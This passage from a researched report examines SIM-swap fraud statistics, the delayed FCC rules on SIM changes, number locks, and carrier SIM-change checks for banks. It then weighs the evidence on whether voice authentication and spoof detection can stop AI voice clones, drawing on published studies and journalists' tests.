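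IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type, so if a victim loses a phone number and then the money in an investment account, the complaint may appear under identity theft or another heading instead of SIM swap. The FBI defines a SIM swap as the use of "unsophisticated social engineering techniques" against a carrier, which doesn't describe bribery well. Most victims never learn how the attacker persuaded the carrier, so they can't classify the crime reliably.

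Both series omit victims who don't report the crime and attempts that the carrier stopped. They also don't give the total number of SIM changes, so they can't show what share was fraudulent. The carriers hold much of this information. EPIC, a US privacy group, asked the FCC to make them report fraud incidents.

The statistics are also of little use for measuring AI's role. IC3 marks a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI in any way. In 2025, it marked only 14 of the 971 SIM-swap complaints. Those 14, with losses of $13,082, did not necessarily involve voice cloning. But the low number isn't good evidence that cloning is rare, because the victim is not on the line when an attacker phones the carrier and would not hear the voice.

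### What the FCC's rules require

In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules on SIM changes and number transfers. According to the law firm HWG (2023), carriers must use reasonable methods to confirm the requester's identity, have a process for failed attempts, notify the customer of a request and offer an account lock. Heitmann and Pringle add that carriers must investigate fraud and put it right promptly.

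For SIM changes, the rules forbid carriers to rely on four kinds of information:

- readily available biographical details, such as a birth date, a home address or the last four digits of a Social Security number
- account information, such as an account number or the amount of a bill
- recent payments
- call records

The last two account for all 30 swaps in which the Princeton callers passed a check, but banning them would not have prevented the nine swaps that staff granted without any check. The rules also require carriers to stop employees from seeing a customer's records until the customer has proved who they are, so staff would not be able to offer those details as hints.

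Carriers must also review their methods at least once a year and train staff to recognise suspicious requests and possible victims. Lebara is British and not subject to these rules, but the adviser who told Beth to ignore the message could have benefited from training in recognising victims.

The rules require carriers to use "secure methods" that are reasonably designed to confirm identity. They do not specify a method, and they do not exclude comparing a caller's voice with a stored sample. They also make exceptions under the Safe Connections Act of 2022, a law that helps survivors of domestic abuse separate their phone lines from an abuser's account. A survivor may not be the registered account holder and may be unable to pass the usual checks.

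#### Legal status in 2026

The rules were not binding as of 4 June 2026. The FCC (2023) published them with an effective date of 8 January 2024, but postponed the parts that require carriers to collect information. Carriers had until 8 July 2024 to comply with the rest. On 5 July, according to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024), the FCC partly granted a request from three industry associations and suspended every compliance deadline until the Office of Management and Budget finished its review. EPIC had asked the FCC not to delay.

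The budget office approved the rules on 15 January 2025. A month later, Heitmann and Pringle thought the rules would probably take effect within 90 days, but the FCC still had to announce a date. Nearly 17 months after the approval, carriers still did not have to comply, according to the eCFR text of the SIM-change rule. Six of the rule's paragraphs, including those for failed attempts, notices and locks, contained only the word "Reserved".

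Carriers' legal obligation to follow the rules therefore can't have caused the fall in US complaints. The biggest drop, from 2022 to 2023, came almost entirely before the FCC adopted the rules. Some carriers may have improved their checks in anticipation, but the statistics can't show whether they did.

Because of the delay, US rules in mid-2026 set more specific requirements for getting call records over the phone than for taking over the number itself. Under a separate rule already in force, a carrier may give out call records during a customer's phone call only if the customer first provides a password, and staff can't use biographical or account details to prompt it. Otherwise the carrier has to send the records to the address on file or call the customer's number. Carriers still had a general duty to take reasonable measures against unauthorised access to customer information, under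 the same law as Terpin's surviving claim.

Even a binding duty to notify customers would help only if the notice arrived before the swap or went somewhere other than the customer's number, because a text sent afterwards reaches the attacker. The carrier must also act quickly on the customer's reply. One customer, Joanne, saw a text thanking her for requesting a SIM swap and phoned Vodafone immediately, but it took ten days to get her number back. Ofcom, the UK telecoms regulator, sets no deadline for returning numbers, saying every case is different.

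### Number locks

A number lock blocks SIM changes, transfers to another carrier, or both, until the owner turns it off. Carriers can offer one without waiting for the FCC. T-Mobile calls its versions SIM Protection and Port-Out Protection.

In November 2026 T-Mobile said that successful SIM swaps against its customers had fallen by more than 99 per cent since 2022. The figure comes from the company and doesn't isolate the effect of locks, because T-Mobile also credits tighter identity checks and biometric verification, Keverenge reports. T-Mobile restricted customers from changing SIMs themselves in 2022, then brought the option back through its app in 2025. Keverenge's report of the announcement gives percentages but no number of swaps, so readers can't tell how many customers were still affected.

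As a rough comparison, total US SIM-swap complaints to IC3 fell by 52 per cent between 2022 and 2025. If T-Mobile's fell by 99 per cent and those at other carriers stayed level, T-Mobile must have accounted for slightly more than half of the 2022 total. If its share was smaller, complaints about other carriers must also have fallen. IC3 does not publish complaints by carrier, so outsiders cannot check this.

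A lock protects a number only if the procedure for removing it is also secure. A customer who loses the phone with the carrier's app on it also loses the easiest way to turn the lock off, and may have to ask an employee to do it. If that employee accepts the answers to two knowledge questions as proof of identity, an attacker who knows the answers can have the lock removed and then request the SIM swap.

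Insiders are a more serious problem. Terpin's extra passcode was supposed to prevent anyone from moving his number without it, but the shop worker could do so anyway. A lock on a number stops a bribed employee only if the carrier's software blocks the change no matter who requests it. But some customers will lose both their phone and their login, so the carrier needs at least a few people who can override the lock. Having fewer of them gives an attacker fewer people to bribe, but makes honest customers wait longer.

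### Asking whether the SIM has changed

Before trusting a texted passcode, a bank can ask the carrier whether the customer's SIM changed recently. CAMARA, an open-source telecoms project, publishes a standard way to do this. The bank sends the phone number and a period in hours, and the carrier's system reports whether the SIM changed within that period. Another version of the query returns the date of the last change. If the SIM changed recently, the bank can delay the payment or ask for a different proof.

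Unlike a lock on the number, a check of SIM-swap records can catch a swap made by an insider. A bribed employee who uses the carrier's normal system leaves the same record as an honest one, and the bank sees it when it checks. The check fails if the insider can alter the record or if the bank never asks for it.

Weak evidence suggests that checking for recent SIM changes reduces fraud. In the late 2010s, banks in Mozambique began blocking transactions for 48 to 72 hours after a SIM change, and people involved reported a steep fall in fraud. No controlled comparison of banks with and without the check appears to be public.

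An attacker who expects the check can wait until the period has passed, if the owner doesn't notice the dead phone first. The check also misses attackers who divert the victim's calls or trick the victim into reading out the passcode, because neither method changes the SIM. Carriers also legitimately reassign numbers that former customers gave up, and months later the new holder's SIM will no longer look new. Keverenge mentions concerns that recycled numbers could give their new holders access to private conversations in Garmin Messenger.

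The rate of false rejects depends on when the bank runs the check. Suppose customers change their SIM once every 1,000 days on average, and the bank looks for changes in the past three days. On a typical day the check will flag about 0.3 per cent of honest customers, which is low enough to accept for protecting large payments. The rate will be far higher among people recovering an account after losing a phone, because most of them have just replaced their SIM. The woman who left her phone on the train would be flagged as soon as her carrier restored her number. Her bank should send the code somewhere else or ask for another proof, but it has no reason to treat the new SIM alone as a sign of fraud.

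## A voice as proof of identity

A customer who has lost her phone can still identify herself by voice on a borrowed one. She can't forget her voice, and it doesn't appear in leaked files of birth dates and account numbers. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, told KQED that banks had to try something new because personal data is so easy to obtain.

### How software compares two voices

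Speaker verification software compares a caller's voice with a stored sample. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, describe how a typical system works:

1. The developer trains a neural network on recordings of many speakers. The network learns to turn a stretch of speech into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that two recordings of one person give similar lists and recordings of different people give dissimilar ones.
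2. The customer enrols by speaking for a while. The software computes an embedding from her speech and stores it as her voiceprint.
3. When someone later calls in her name, the software computes an embedding from the new speech and scores its similarity to the voiceprint.
4. The software accepts the caller if the score reaches a set threshold.

Cosine similarity is a common score. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the lists' sizes. A list's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the voiceprint is (3, 4) and a call gives (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96 out of 1. A stranger whose speech gives (4, −3) scores 0.

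The organisation usually chooses the threshold. In Amazon's Voice ID, a product for call centres, it could be any whole number from 0 to 100, according to *AuthenticationConfiguration*, a technical page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

Some systems ask every caller for the same phrase, so an attacker could play back a recording of the owner saying it. Kamel and colleagues date the first documented attack of this kind to the 1990s. Other systems ask for a random phrase or listen to ordinary conversation. An old recording is unlikely to contain the right words, but a voice clone can say whatever words the attacker needs.

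The comparison also works only if the stored voice belongs to the owner. When callers enrol a voiceprint, the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) asks for details including a tax or business number and a date of birth, according to its *Privacy notice* (2026). If leaked data were enough to pass an enrolment check, an attacker could register their own voice, and the software would reject the real owner.

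### Choosing a threshold

An owner's score varies from call to call because of colds, background noise and different microphones. Some owners will therefore score lower than some impostors, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

The example below uses invented scores out of 100. Owners average 70, clones 65 and ordinary impostors 30. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

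| Threshold | Owners turned away | Ordinary impostors let in | Clones let in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 99.4% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 93.3% |
| 60 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.1% |
| 70 | 50% | 0.003% | 30.9% |

Raising the threshold lowers the false accept rate and raises the false reject rate. At a threshold of 50, both rates are 2.3 per cent, which is the equal error rate. Researchers use it to compare systems with a single number. A bank may well choose a different threshold, depending on which error does it more harm.

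The equal error rate in this example is calculated only from the scores of owners and ordinary impostors, so it would stay at 2.3 per cent whether the clones averaged 40 or 70. Ordinary impostors are other people speaking in their own voices, which the software rarely scores as similar to the owner's. A clone is meant to match the owner's voice. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloning system that uses embeddings from a speaker verification model to imitate new voices. The attacker's software and the bank's software may therefore measure similarity in much the same way.

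Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 cuts the number of ordinary impostors accepted by about 94%, but the number of clones accepted by only about 25%. Stopping most of the clones requires a threshold of 70, which also rejects half the account owners.

### How cloning works and how much speech it needs

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes voice cloning in two steps. One network captures the features of a person's voice, and another applies them to new speech. Text-to-speech cloning generates that speech from written text, while voice conversion takes a recording of someone else and changes the voice but keeps the words.

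A voice agent can use text-to-speech because it already produces its replies as text. A human impostor who wants to do the talking can speak normally and use voice conversion to sound like the account owner.

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists how much recorded speech six current systems need to copy a voice. Of the five text-to-speech systems, the least demanding need 30 seconds to two minutes, and the most demanding needs 20 to 30 minutes. The one voice conversion system needs 10 to 30 minutes. Copying a voice with the three commercial systems costs about $0.73 to $645.

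Some newer tools can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* cites an experiment in which three seconds gave an 85 per cent "voice match", but that figure doesn't measure the chance of passing a bank's check. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner left out methods that work from five seconds of speech because earlier research had found that the resulting clones fooled human listeners only half the time. They assumed that the attacker had about 15 minutes of speech. A voicemail greeting is much shorter than that, but someone who posts videos or records a podcast may have published hours of speech.

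### The 2023 attack study

In a 2023 study, Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo in Canada examined whether clones could get through the strictest kind of voice login, which makes three checks. Speaker verification compares the voice with the owner's, spoof detection checks whether the speech is live and human, and a transcription program confirms that the caller said the random phrase requested.

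Researchers tested 14 spoof detectors from academic research, two commercial transcription programs and five speaker verification systems, including Amazon's Voice ID. They used 474 cloned samples of 48 people's voices, taken from a public collection made in 2019. They also made an altered version of each clone that hid the traces spoof detectors use to recognise machine speech.

| Check | Clones that passed | Altered clones that passed |
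|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification, five systems | 60% to 99.8% | 65% to 100% |
| Voice ID alone | 69% | 65% |
| Spoof detection, 14 systems | 2% to 4% | 12% to 66% |
| All three checks, up to three attempts | 0% to 12% | 5% to 92% |
| All three checks, up to six attempts | 0% to 22% | 10% to 99% |

An unaltered clone usually passed at the first attempt without spoof detection, and nearly always failed with it. Altering the clones made little difference to Voice ID but got many more of them past the spoof detectors. A voice login therefore depends heavily on its spoof detector to stop clones.

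Kassis and Hengartner measured how often a single attempt succeeded, then calculated the 99 per cent figure for six attempts by assuming that each attempt was independent. For the weakest combination of systems, a single attempt succeeded about 57 per cent of the time. If some people's voices are hard to clone, attackers who fail once against them will probably keep failing, and the true rate after six attempts would be lower than 99 per cent.

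The success rates are also higher than typical 2019 clones would have achieved, because the researchers listened to several thousand clones and kept those good enough to fool a person. Cloning has improved since then, so the selection may matter less now.

Amazon's Voice ID had no spoof detector when the researchers tested it. Amazon added one after they reported their findings, but they did not test that version. They also contacted other leading suppliers and got no reply. The study is therefore better evidence about voice comparison in general than about any complete commercial product.

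#### Over the phone

A phone line removes the higher frequencies of a voice and compresses the rest. Kassis and Hengartner tested whether this would stop the attack by sending the same samples through phone calls to a call-centre line they had set up. Only eight of the spoof detectors could handle phone audio.

Unaltered clones passed these eight detectors between 1.5 and 14 per cent of the time. Seven of the detectors let through more unaltered clones by phone than with clean audio, perhaps partly because the researchers had reset some thresholds for phone sound. Altered clones passed between 6 and 57 per cent of the time. Compared with clean audio, they passed five detectors more often by phone and three less often, so the phone line was not a dependable defence.

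These phone results cover only spoof detection. The Voice ID result is the closest the study comes to testing speaker verification by phone, since Voice ID was designed for calls.

### A 2026 test with newer clones

Hong and colleagues tested more recent cloning tools in a laboratory. They trained three freely available systems on 20 minutes of recorded speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set the speaker verification threshold for a false accept rate of 0.01 per cent, which means accepting one ordinary impostor in 10,000.

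Clones from the two text-to-speech systems passed 56.2 and 82.7 per cent of the time, and those from the voice conversion system passed 43.1 per cent. Even the lowest of these rates was more than 4,000 times the false accept rate.

A higher threshold would not have solved the problem. On this similarity scale, recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, and the most successful clones averaged 0.68. A threshold of 0.68 would still let in roughly half of those clones and turn away many account owners.

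According to the paper's summary, clones bypassed "commercial" systems, but the researchers trained the verification model themselves on a public collection of celebrity recordings. A bank's system might do better on its own customers and phone lines. The test also used 20 minutes of speech per person, so it doesn't show how well a clone made from a voicemail greeting would work. No published test appears to have sent current clones over a real phone line to a speaker verification system that a bank uses.

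### Journalists' tests and live cases

Journalists have tested voice clones on their own accounts. IT Brew (2023) cites a February 2023 test by a Vice reporter as a sign that attacks on voice login were no longer confined to the laboratory. The reporter got into his Lloyds Bank account using his date of birth and an AI-generated copy of his voice. Lloyds replied that its voice check was optional and more secure than knowledge questions.

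A month later, a Guardian Australia journalist got into his own account at Centrelink, Australia's social security service. He used his customer reference number and AI-generated audio of his voice, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*. Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, had told customers on its website that its voice verification system could "tell when someone is pretending to be you", Cyber Daily reports. The agency had used the system on 56,000 calls every working day in the 2021–22 financial year.

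In November 2024 the BBC reported that a clone of its own reporter's voice had passed the voice checks at two British banks, Santander and Halifax.

In the Lloyds and Centrelink tests, the caller also had to give a date of birth or a customer number, which an attacker might have from leaked data. The tests show that clones can get through, but not how often, since journalists are more likely to publish a success than a failure. A reporter calling from their own phone may also have passed a check on the phone number that ran in the background.

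Confirmed thefts in which a clone beat speaker verification software are harder to find. Kamel and colleagues list three large frauds as evidence that attacks on voice authentication are real: €220,000 from a British energy company in 2019, about $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates in 2020, and $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in 2024. In all three, an employee trusted what seemed to be a familiar person, so the cases show that cloned voices can fool people but are weak evidence about software that compares voiceprints.

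The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024 and that voice fraud in banking rose by roughly 30 per cent in 2025. It doesn't give the number of these attacks that involved a voice login or the number that succeeded.

### NIST's ban on voice comparison

The 2025 edition of the US *Digital Identity Guidelines* allows organisations to use fingerprints and faces under certain conditions but forbids them to compare voices. NIST wrote the guidelines for federal agencies' online services, so private banks don't have to follow them.

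NIST gives several reasons for limiting biometrics in general:

- A system's false accept rate doesn't account for people who actively impersonate the owner.
- A biometric comparison gives a probability, whereas a password or cryptographic key is either right or wrong.
- Biometric traits aren't secrets, and other people can often get copies online.
- Few organisations have the technology that would let them cancel a stolen biometric record and issue a new one.
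- Storing biometric data centrally creates privacy risks.

NIST gives no separate reason for banning voice, but the ban appears in the paragraph on detecting fake samples, next to a requirement that face recognition systems include such detection. This suggests that NIST doesn't trust current methods to tell a real voice from a fake one.

A speaker verification model can meet NIST's accuracy requirement and still accept cloned voices. For the biometrics it does allow, NIST requires a false accept rate of one in 10,000 or better, measured on people who make no effort to impersonate the owner. It also recommends that fewer than 7 per cent of deliberate impersonation attempts succeed. In Hong and colleagues' study, a model set to the one-in-10,000 standard, with no spoof detector, accepted 43 to 83 per cent of deliberate impersonation attempts.

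Even without the ban, a voice check over an ordinary phone line would break other parts of the guidelines. An organisation that compares biometrics on its own servers must first verify the device that captures the sample, but a bank can't verify a borrowed phone. The guidelines also allow biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a security key, which someone who has just lost their only authenticator doesn't have.

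### Who still uses voice login

Several large organisations have kept voice login since the journalists' tests. However, no public register lists which banks use it, and banks' web pages are often undated.

Services Australia still lets customers use their voice as proof of identity. Its *Create your voiceprint* tells customers they can enrol by phone and then won't need a PIN or security questions when they call. The Australian Taxation Office was still enrolling and verifying callers' voices in January 2026.

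In Britain, Halifax uses voice recognition as one way to identify customers, according to a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The service also said that the method doesn't suit everyone and that Halifax may reasonably refuse to discuss its security systems. In 2024, Biometric Update reported that Bank of Ireland planned to introduce voice checks for phone customers.

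In the United States, PLANADVISER names TIAA, Transamerica, Fidelity, Schwab and Empower as financial firms that use voice-based tools to verify customers. Fidelity tells customers that its system recognises them during natural conversation, so they no longer need to enter PINs or passwords when they call. Schwab says in an article that synthetic voices are "no match for sophisticated technology" like its own, but the article gives no test results. Services Australia made a similar promise before a journalist got past its system with a cloned voice.

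Some suppliers have withdrawn from voice authentication. Amazon closed Voice ID to new customers in May 2025, and AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives 20 May 2026 as the date existing customers would lose access. Amazon recommended that they move to Pindrop, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*.

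CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* reports that Google has also left the market and that Microsoft seems to be retreating. Microsoft bought Nuance, the dominant supplier, in 2022. An industry consultant told CX Today that Nuance's main voice product hadn't officially been on sale since July 2024, though companies were still buying and using it. Genesys, which makes call-centre software, announced that support for Nuance's biometric tools on one of its platforms would end on 30 June 2026, but later revised some of its dates.

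These withdrawals aren't good evidence that clones defeated the products. CX Today describes voice biometrics as a marginal business for all three companies and says costs and privacy laws kept many potential customers away. But banks that lose a supplier must either buy another voice system or go back to checks such as PINs and knowledge questions.

### Voice as one signal among several

Defenders of voice checks rarely argue that a voice is enough on its own. Nuance recommends combining it with how callers behave, what they say and non-biometric evidence, then using software to estimate the overall risk. Kassis, who helped design the 2023 attack, considers voice authentication better than no additional security. In the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, Hengartner advises companies that use voice as their only proof of identity to consider additional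 or stronger checks.

Their case depends on how many impostors use clones. Suppose owners pass the voice check 95 per cent of the time, impostors without clones 0.01 per cent and impostors who use them 60 per cent. The table shows how much a match increases the odds that the caller is the owner.

| Impostors who use clones | Increase in the odds after a match |
|---|---|
| None | 9,500 times |
| One in ten | 16 times |
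| All | 1.6 times |

Lloyds's claim that voice beats knowledge questions could therefore be true for attackers who have only leaked data. It is much less convincing for an attacker who also has a good recording of the owner, because a voice match then proves very little.

A failed voice check is stronger evidence than a passed one. Even if every impostor uses a clone, impostors in this example fail 40 per cent of the time and owners only 5 per cent, so a failure cuts the odds that the caller is the owner to an eighth of what they were. As with a failed PIN check, the bank loses this evidence if it ignores the failure and moves on to knowledge questions.

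Banks still need another way to verify customers who can't speak, whose voices have changed or whom the software doesn't recognise. An attacker can also ask to use it by claiming to have a sore throat.

Combining signals is also harder in account recovery than in an everyday call. A bank can normally check whether a customer is calling from her usual number or has approved the call in her app. If she has lost her phone, she can do neither, so the bank has to rely more on her voice when she asks to register a new device than when she calls to check her balance.

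## Telling synthetic speech from a live speaker

A voice login depends on its spoof detector to stop clones, as the 2023 attack study showed. The bank also needs to know whether the account owner made the request, which a spoof detector can't determine.

### Synthetic speech and unauthorised requests

People often treat three questions as one: whether the speech is synthetic, whether the voice is the owner's, and whether the owner authorised the request. Spoof detection tests only whether the speech is synthetic, and speaker verification tests only whether the voice matches the owner's. The table gives the true answers for six callers.

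| Caller | Synthetic speech? | Sounds like the owner? | Owner's permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner speaking normally | No | Yes | Yes |
| Owner with an assistive voice copied from old recordings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner with a stock assistive voice | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delegated caller | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Attacker with a voice clone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human impostor using no AI | No | No | No |

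Some people who have lost their speech type their words and let software say them aloud. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists devices for people with speech impairments among the legitimate uses of voice cloning. An account owner whose device copies her earlier voice gives the recovery system the same evidence as an attacker with a good clone. More accurate software can't tell them apart, because the difference is who controls the voice. She needs another way to prove who she is, such as a passkey.

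A bank that refused every synthetic voice would shut out both her and delegated callers, which have to prove their permission by some means other than their voice. It would still admit a human impostor who answers the knowledge questions in his own voice, because even a perfect spoof detector would correctly classify his speech as live.

Forensic voice comparison may not distinguish a cloned voice from the real speaker's. Examiners use a likelihood ratio to express how strongly a recording supports the view that a particular person is speaking. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), modern synthetic speech received ratios that overlapped those of four genuine recordings. The ratio measures speaker identity, and the examiners' procedure included no separate calibrated test for synthetic speech.

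### What spoof detectors learn from

A developer trains a spoof detector on recordings labelled genuine or synthetic. The detector converts each recording into numerical features, which a classifier uses to compute a score. Simple detectors start from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. Most of the best recent ones start from a large neural network already trained on ordinary speech. The developer doesn't specify which signs to look for, so the detector may use any difference between the two groups in its training data.

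Cloning software leaves several kinds of trace. In most text-to-speech systems, an acoustic model turns words into a spectrogram and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound. In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) kept the vocoder of one such system fixed and found that most of the evidence of synthesis came from the acoustic model. When they retrained the acoustic model, existing detectors made more errors on its speech, even though the retraining had not used a detector. Training a detector on the new speech cut its equal error rate (the error rate when missed fakes and false flags are equally common) from 19.4 to 7.5 per cent on a separate collection of speech.

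An ordinary update to a voice-cloning product can make a detector less accurate until the detector's developer retrains it. Kamel and colleagues describe existing defences as largely reactive for similar reasons.

Detectors also pick up patterns unrelated to speech synthesis. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) points out that noise differs between the genuine and fake recordings in some older datasets, so a detector can learn to treat poor sound quality as a sign of a fake. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar fault in a commercial detector, involving the inaudible watermarks that some speech generators add to their output. Adding one such watermark to genuine English speech raised the share that the detector classified as fake from about 4 to 13 per cent.

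The distinction between genuine and synthetic speech is becoming less clear. A neural codec compresses speech with a neural network and then rebuilds it, which can leave traces in a real person's voice like those a vocoder leaves in synthetic speech. Some participants in the main detection competition, ASVspoof 5, asked its organisers what should count as a fake.

### ASVspoof 5 and later evaluations

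ASVspoof has run public competitions since 2015. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the fifth edition's results for 53 teams. The detection test used 138,688 genuine and 542,086 fake recordings, with 16 kinds of attack that did not appear in the training data. Some recordings also went through compression or a simulated phone line.

The organisers later invited five of the best teams to try their systems on samples from older ASVspoof competitions and from a collection of online recordings of celebrities and politicians. Four agreed, and their systems had equal error rates of 3.3 to 4.3 per cent on ASVspoof 5. On the other datasets, the rate was above 10 per cent in 19 of 20 results and reached 26.6 per cent. The systems had learned features of a particular dataset. Better cloning can't explain the increase, because one of the other sets dates from 2015.

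Even these figures overstate how well a detector would work for a bank, because researchers find the equal error rate by choosing the threshold after they know the right answers, while a bank has to choose it beforehand. One of the systems that ranked best at separating real from fake speech produced scores on an unsuitable scale, so it would have treated every recording the same way at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance. Converting the scores with a simple formula corrected most of the problem.

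Average error rates can also obscure a detector's weakness against particular attacks. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 3.6 per cent on ASVspoof 5, but the rate ranged from 0.5 to 7.7 per cent depending on the attack. An attacker can choose the cloning system that works best. The hardest attack for this detector used YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022 whose speech the forensic examiners usually recognised as synthetic.

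Some companies claim much better results. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), by the detector's maker, claims that the detector has an equal error rate of 0.14 per cent on ASVspoof 5 and detects 99.6 per cent of 4.8 million fakes in five public collections. Competitors can't see the answers to the leaderboard test, which is an advantage, but the test uses 4,524 short English clips, so a bank would still need to test the product on its own calls.

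### From the laboratory to the phone

The table compares error rates under easier and harder conditions. The figures come from the ASVspoof 5 follow-up, Müller and colleagues, *RTCFake* (Xue, Yi and colleagues, 2026), and *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026).

| What changed | Equal error rate before | Equal error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Other datasets, for four leading systems | 3.3% to 4.3% | 6.9% to 26.6% |
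| Transmission through apps such as Zoom | 5.4% | 13.8% |
| Playback through a loudspeaker and re-recording | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| Phone and internet compression, for a simple detector | 9.5% | 23.5% |

#### Unfamiliar voices and real recordings

Xue and colleagues sent genuine and synthetic speech through seven calling and messaging apps. The detector in the table had been trained on the same kinds of speech without the apps' distortion. Adding transmitted speech to its training reduced its error rate on app audio to 8.6 per cent, and a further method of theirs reduced it to 6.8 per cent.

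The same detector design did far worse when trained on existing public datasets. Its error rate on speech sent over the apps was 34 to 49 per cent, depending on the dataset, while guessing would give 50. The rate was already 30 to 51 per cent before transmission, so unfamiliar speech caused most of these errors. The performance of Hong and colleagues' detector also collapsed on eight text-to-speech systems absent from its training data.

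Detectors also struggle with fakes that people have circulated. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested freely available audio detectors on fakes from 2024 and measured how well they ranked fake recordings above real ones. Their scores fell by an average of 48 per cent from their level on academic datasets, a drop that would leave a near-perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial products did better, and the best of eight was right 89 per cent of the time, according to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026). The same paper cites a test on social media fakes in 14 languages, in which eleven academic detectors had equal error rates of 40 to 50 per cent.

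#### Compression and playback

Compression can make a detector mistake genuine speech for synthetic speech, and playback can cause the opposite error. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) traced a detector's poor result on ASVspoof 5 to errors on compressed genuine speech, while its accuracy on fakes was nearly perfect. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that two neural codecs at low data rates mainly harmed the recognition of genuine speech, though a third harmed the recognition of fakes more. An account owner calling over a poor connection may therefore sound synthetic to a detector.

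Playing a clone through a loudspeaker mainly helps the attacker. In Müller and colleagues' tests, playback cut the detection rate for one cloning system from 100 to 59 per cent, while the detector's recognition of genuine speech stayed at 98 per cent. Retraining the detector with the acoustics of the test rooms lowered the overall equal error rate from 18.2 to about 11 per cent. *ReplayFactor* (2026) notes that detectors trained on replayed fakes still struggle with new cloning systems and new loudspeakers.

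The test closest to account recovery comes from a Microsoft paper, *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), in which 80 people in various countries role-played honest and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre. They chose among ten text-to-speech tools and used at least 16 types of device. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of genuine speech, the researchers' preferred detector caught 88.2 per cent of clones fed directly into the call and 76.3 per cent of those played through a loudspeaker.

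Those rates are much better than the results above, which were close to guessing, probably because the researchers had trained the detector on fakes sent through real phone calls. This training helped more than switching to a larger model. But in a test where nobody stood to gain real money, the detector still missed roughly one in eight clones fed directly into the call and nearly one in four played through a loudspeaker.

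### How well people hear the difference

If software gives an uncertain result, a bank might ask its staff to listen. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how well people recognize cloned voices in two controlled online studies. They cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. Most of the clips lasted only a few seconds.

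Listeners in one study were good at telling people apart, but usually accepted a voice clone as the person it copied. The 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being warned that some voices might be synthetic. The median listener answered "same" for 100 per cent of pairs from one real person, 83 per cent of pairs that combined a real person with their clone, and 11 per cent of pairs from two people with similar voices.

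Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. On average, they correctly identified 67.4 per cent of real voices and 60.8 per cent of clones, so they mistook 32.6 per cent of real voices for clones. When a listener this accurate judges a caller's voice to be synthetic, the odds that it is synthetic rise by a factor of only about 1.9 (60.8 ÷ 32.6).

A larger study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on 138 speech systems. Listeners caught 75 to 77 per cent of fakes from the types of system easiest to detect, but only 61 to 66 per cent from commercial services and systems built on language models. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also found that listeners were biased towards calling clones human.

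Brief training may not help people recognize synthetic speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices.

Listeners may be better at telling synthetic speech from real speech when it is longer and unscripted. In a follow-up study of 30 people by Barrington and colleagues, median accuracy was 57 per cent for scripted clips and 77 per cent for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. However, their listeners only had to judge the voices, while a bank employee also has to follow a procedure and help the customer.

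### One million calls

A detector with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a bank receives one million calls, 0.1 per cent from clones and the rest from genuine callers. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the clones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the genuine callers.

- Clones flagged: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- Genuine callers flagged: 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980
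- All callers flagged: 950 + 19,980 = 20,930
- Share of flagged callers who are genuine: 19,980 ÷ 20,930 = 95.5 per cent

If the bank refuses service to every flagged caller, it turns away 21 genuine callers for each clone it stops, and 50 clones still get through. The false flag rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.095 per cent for even half of the flagged callers to be clones.

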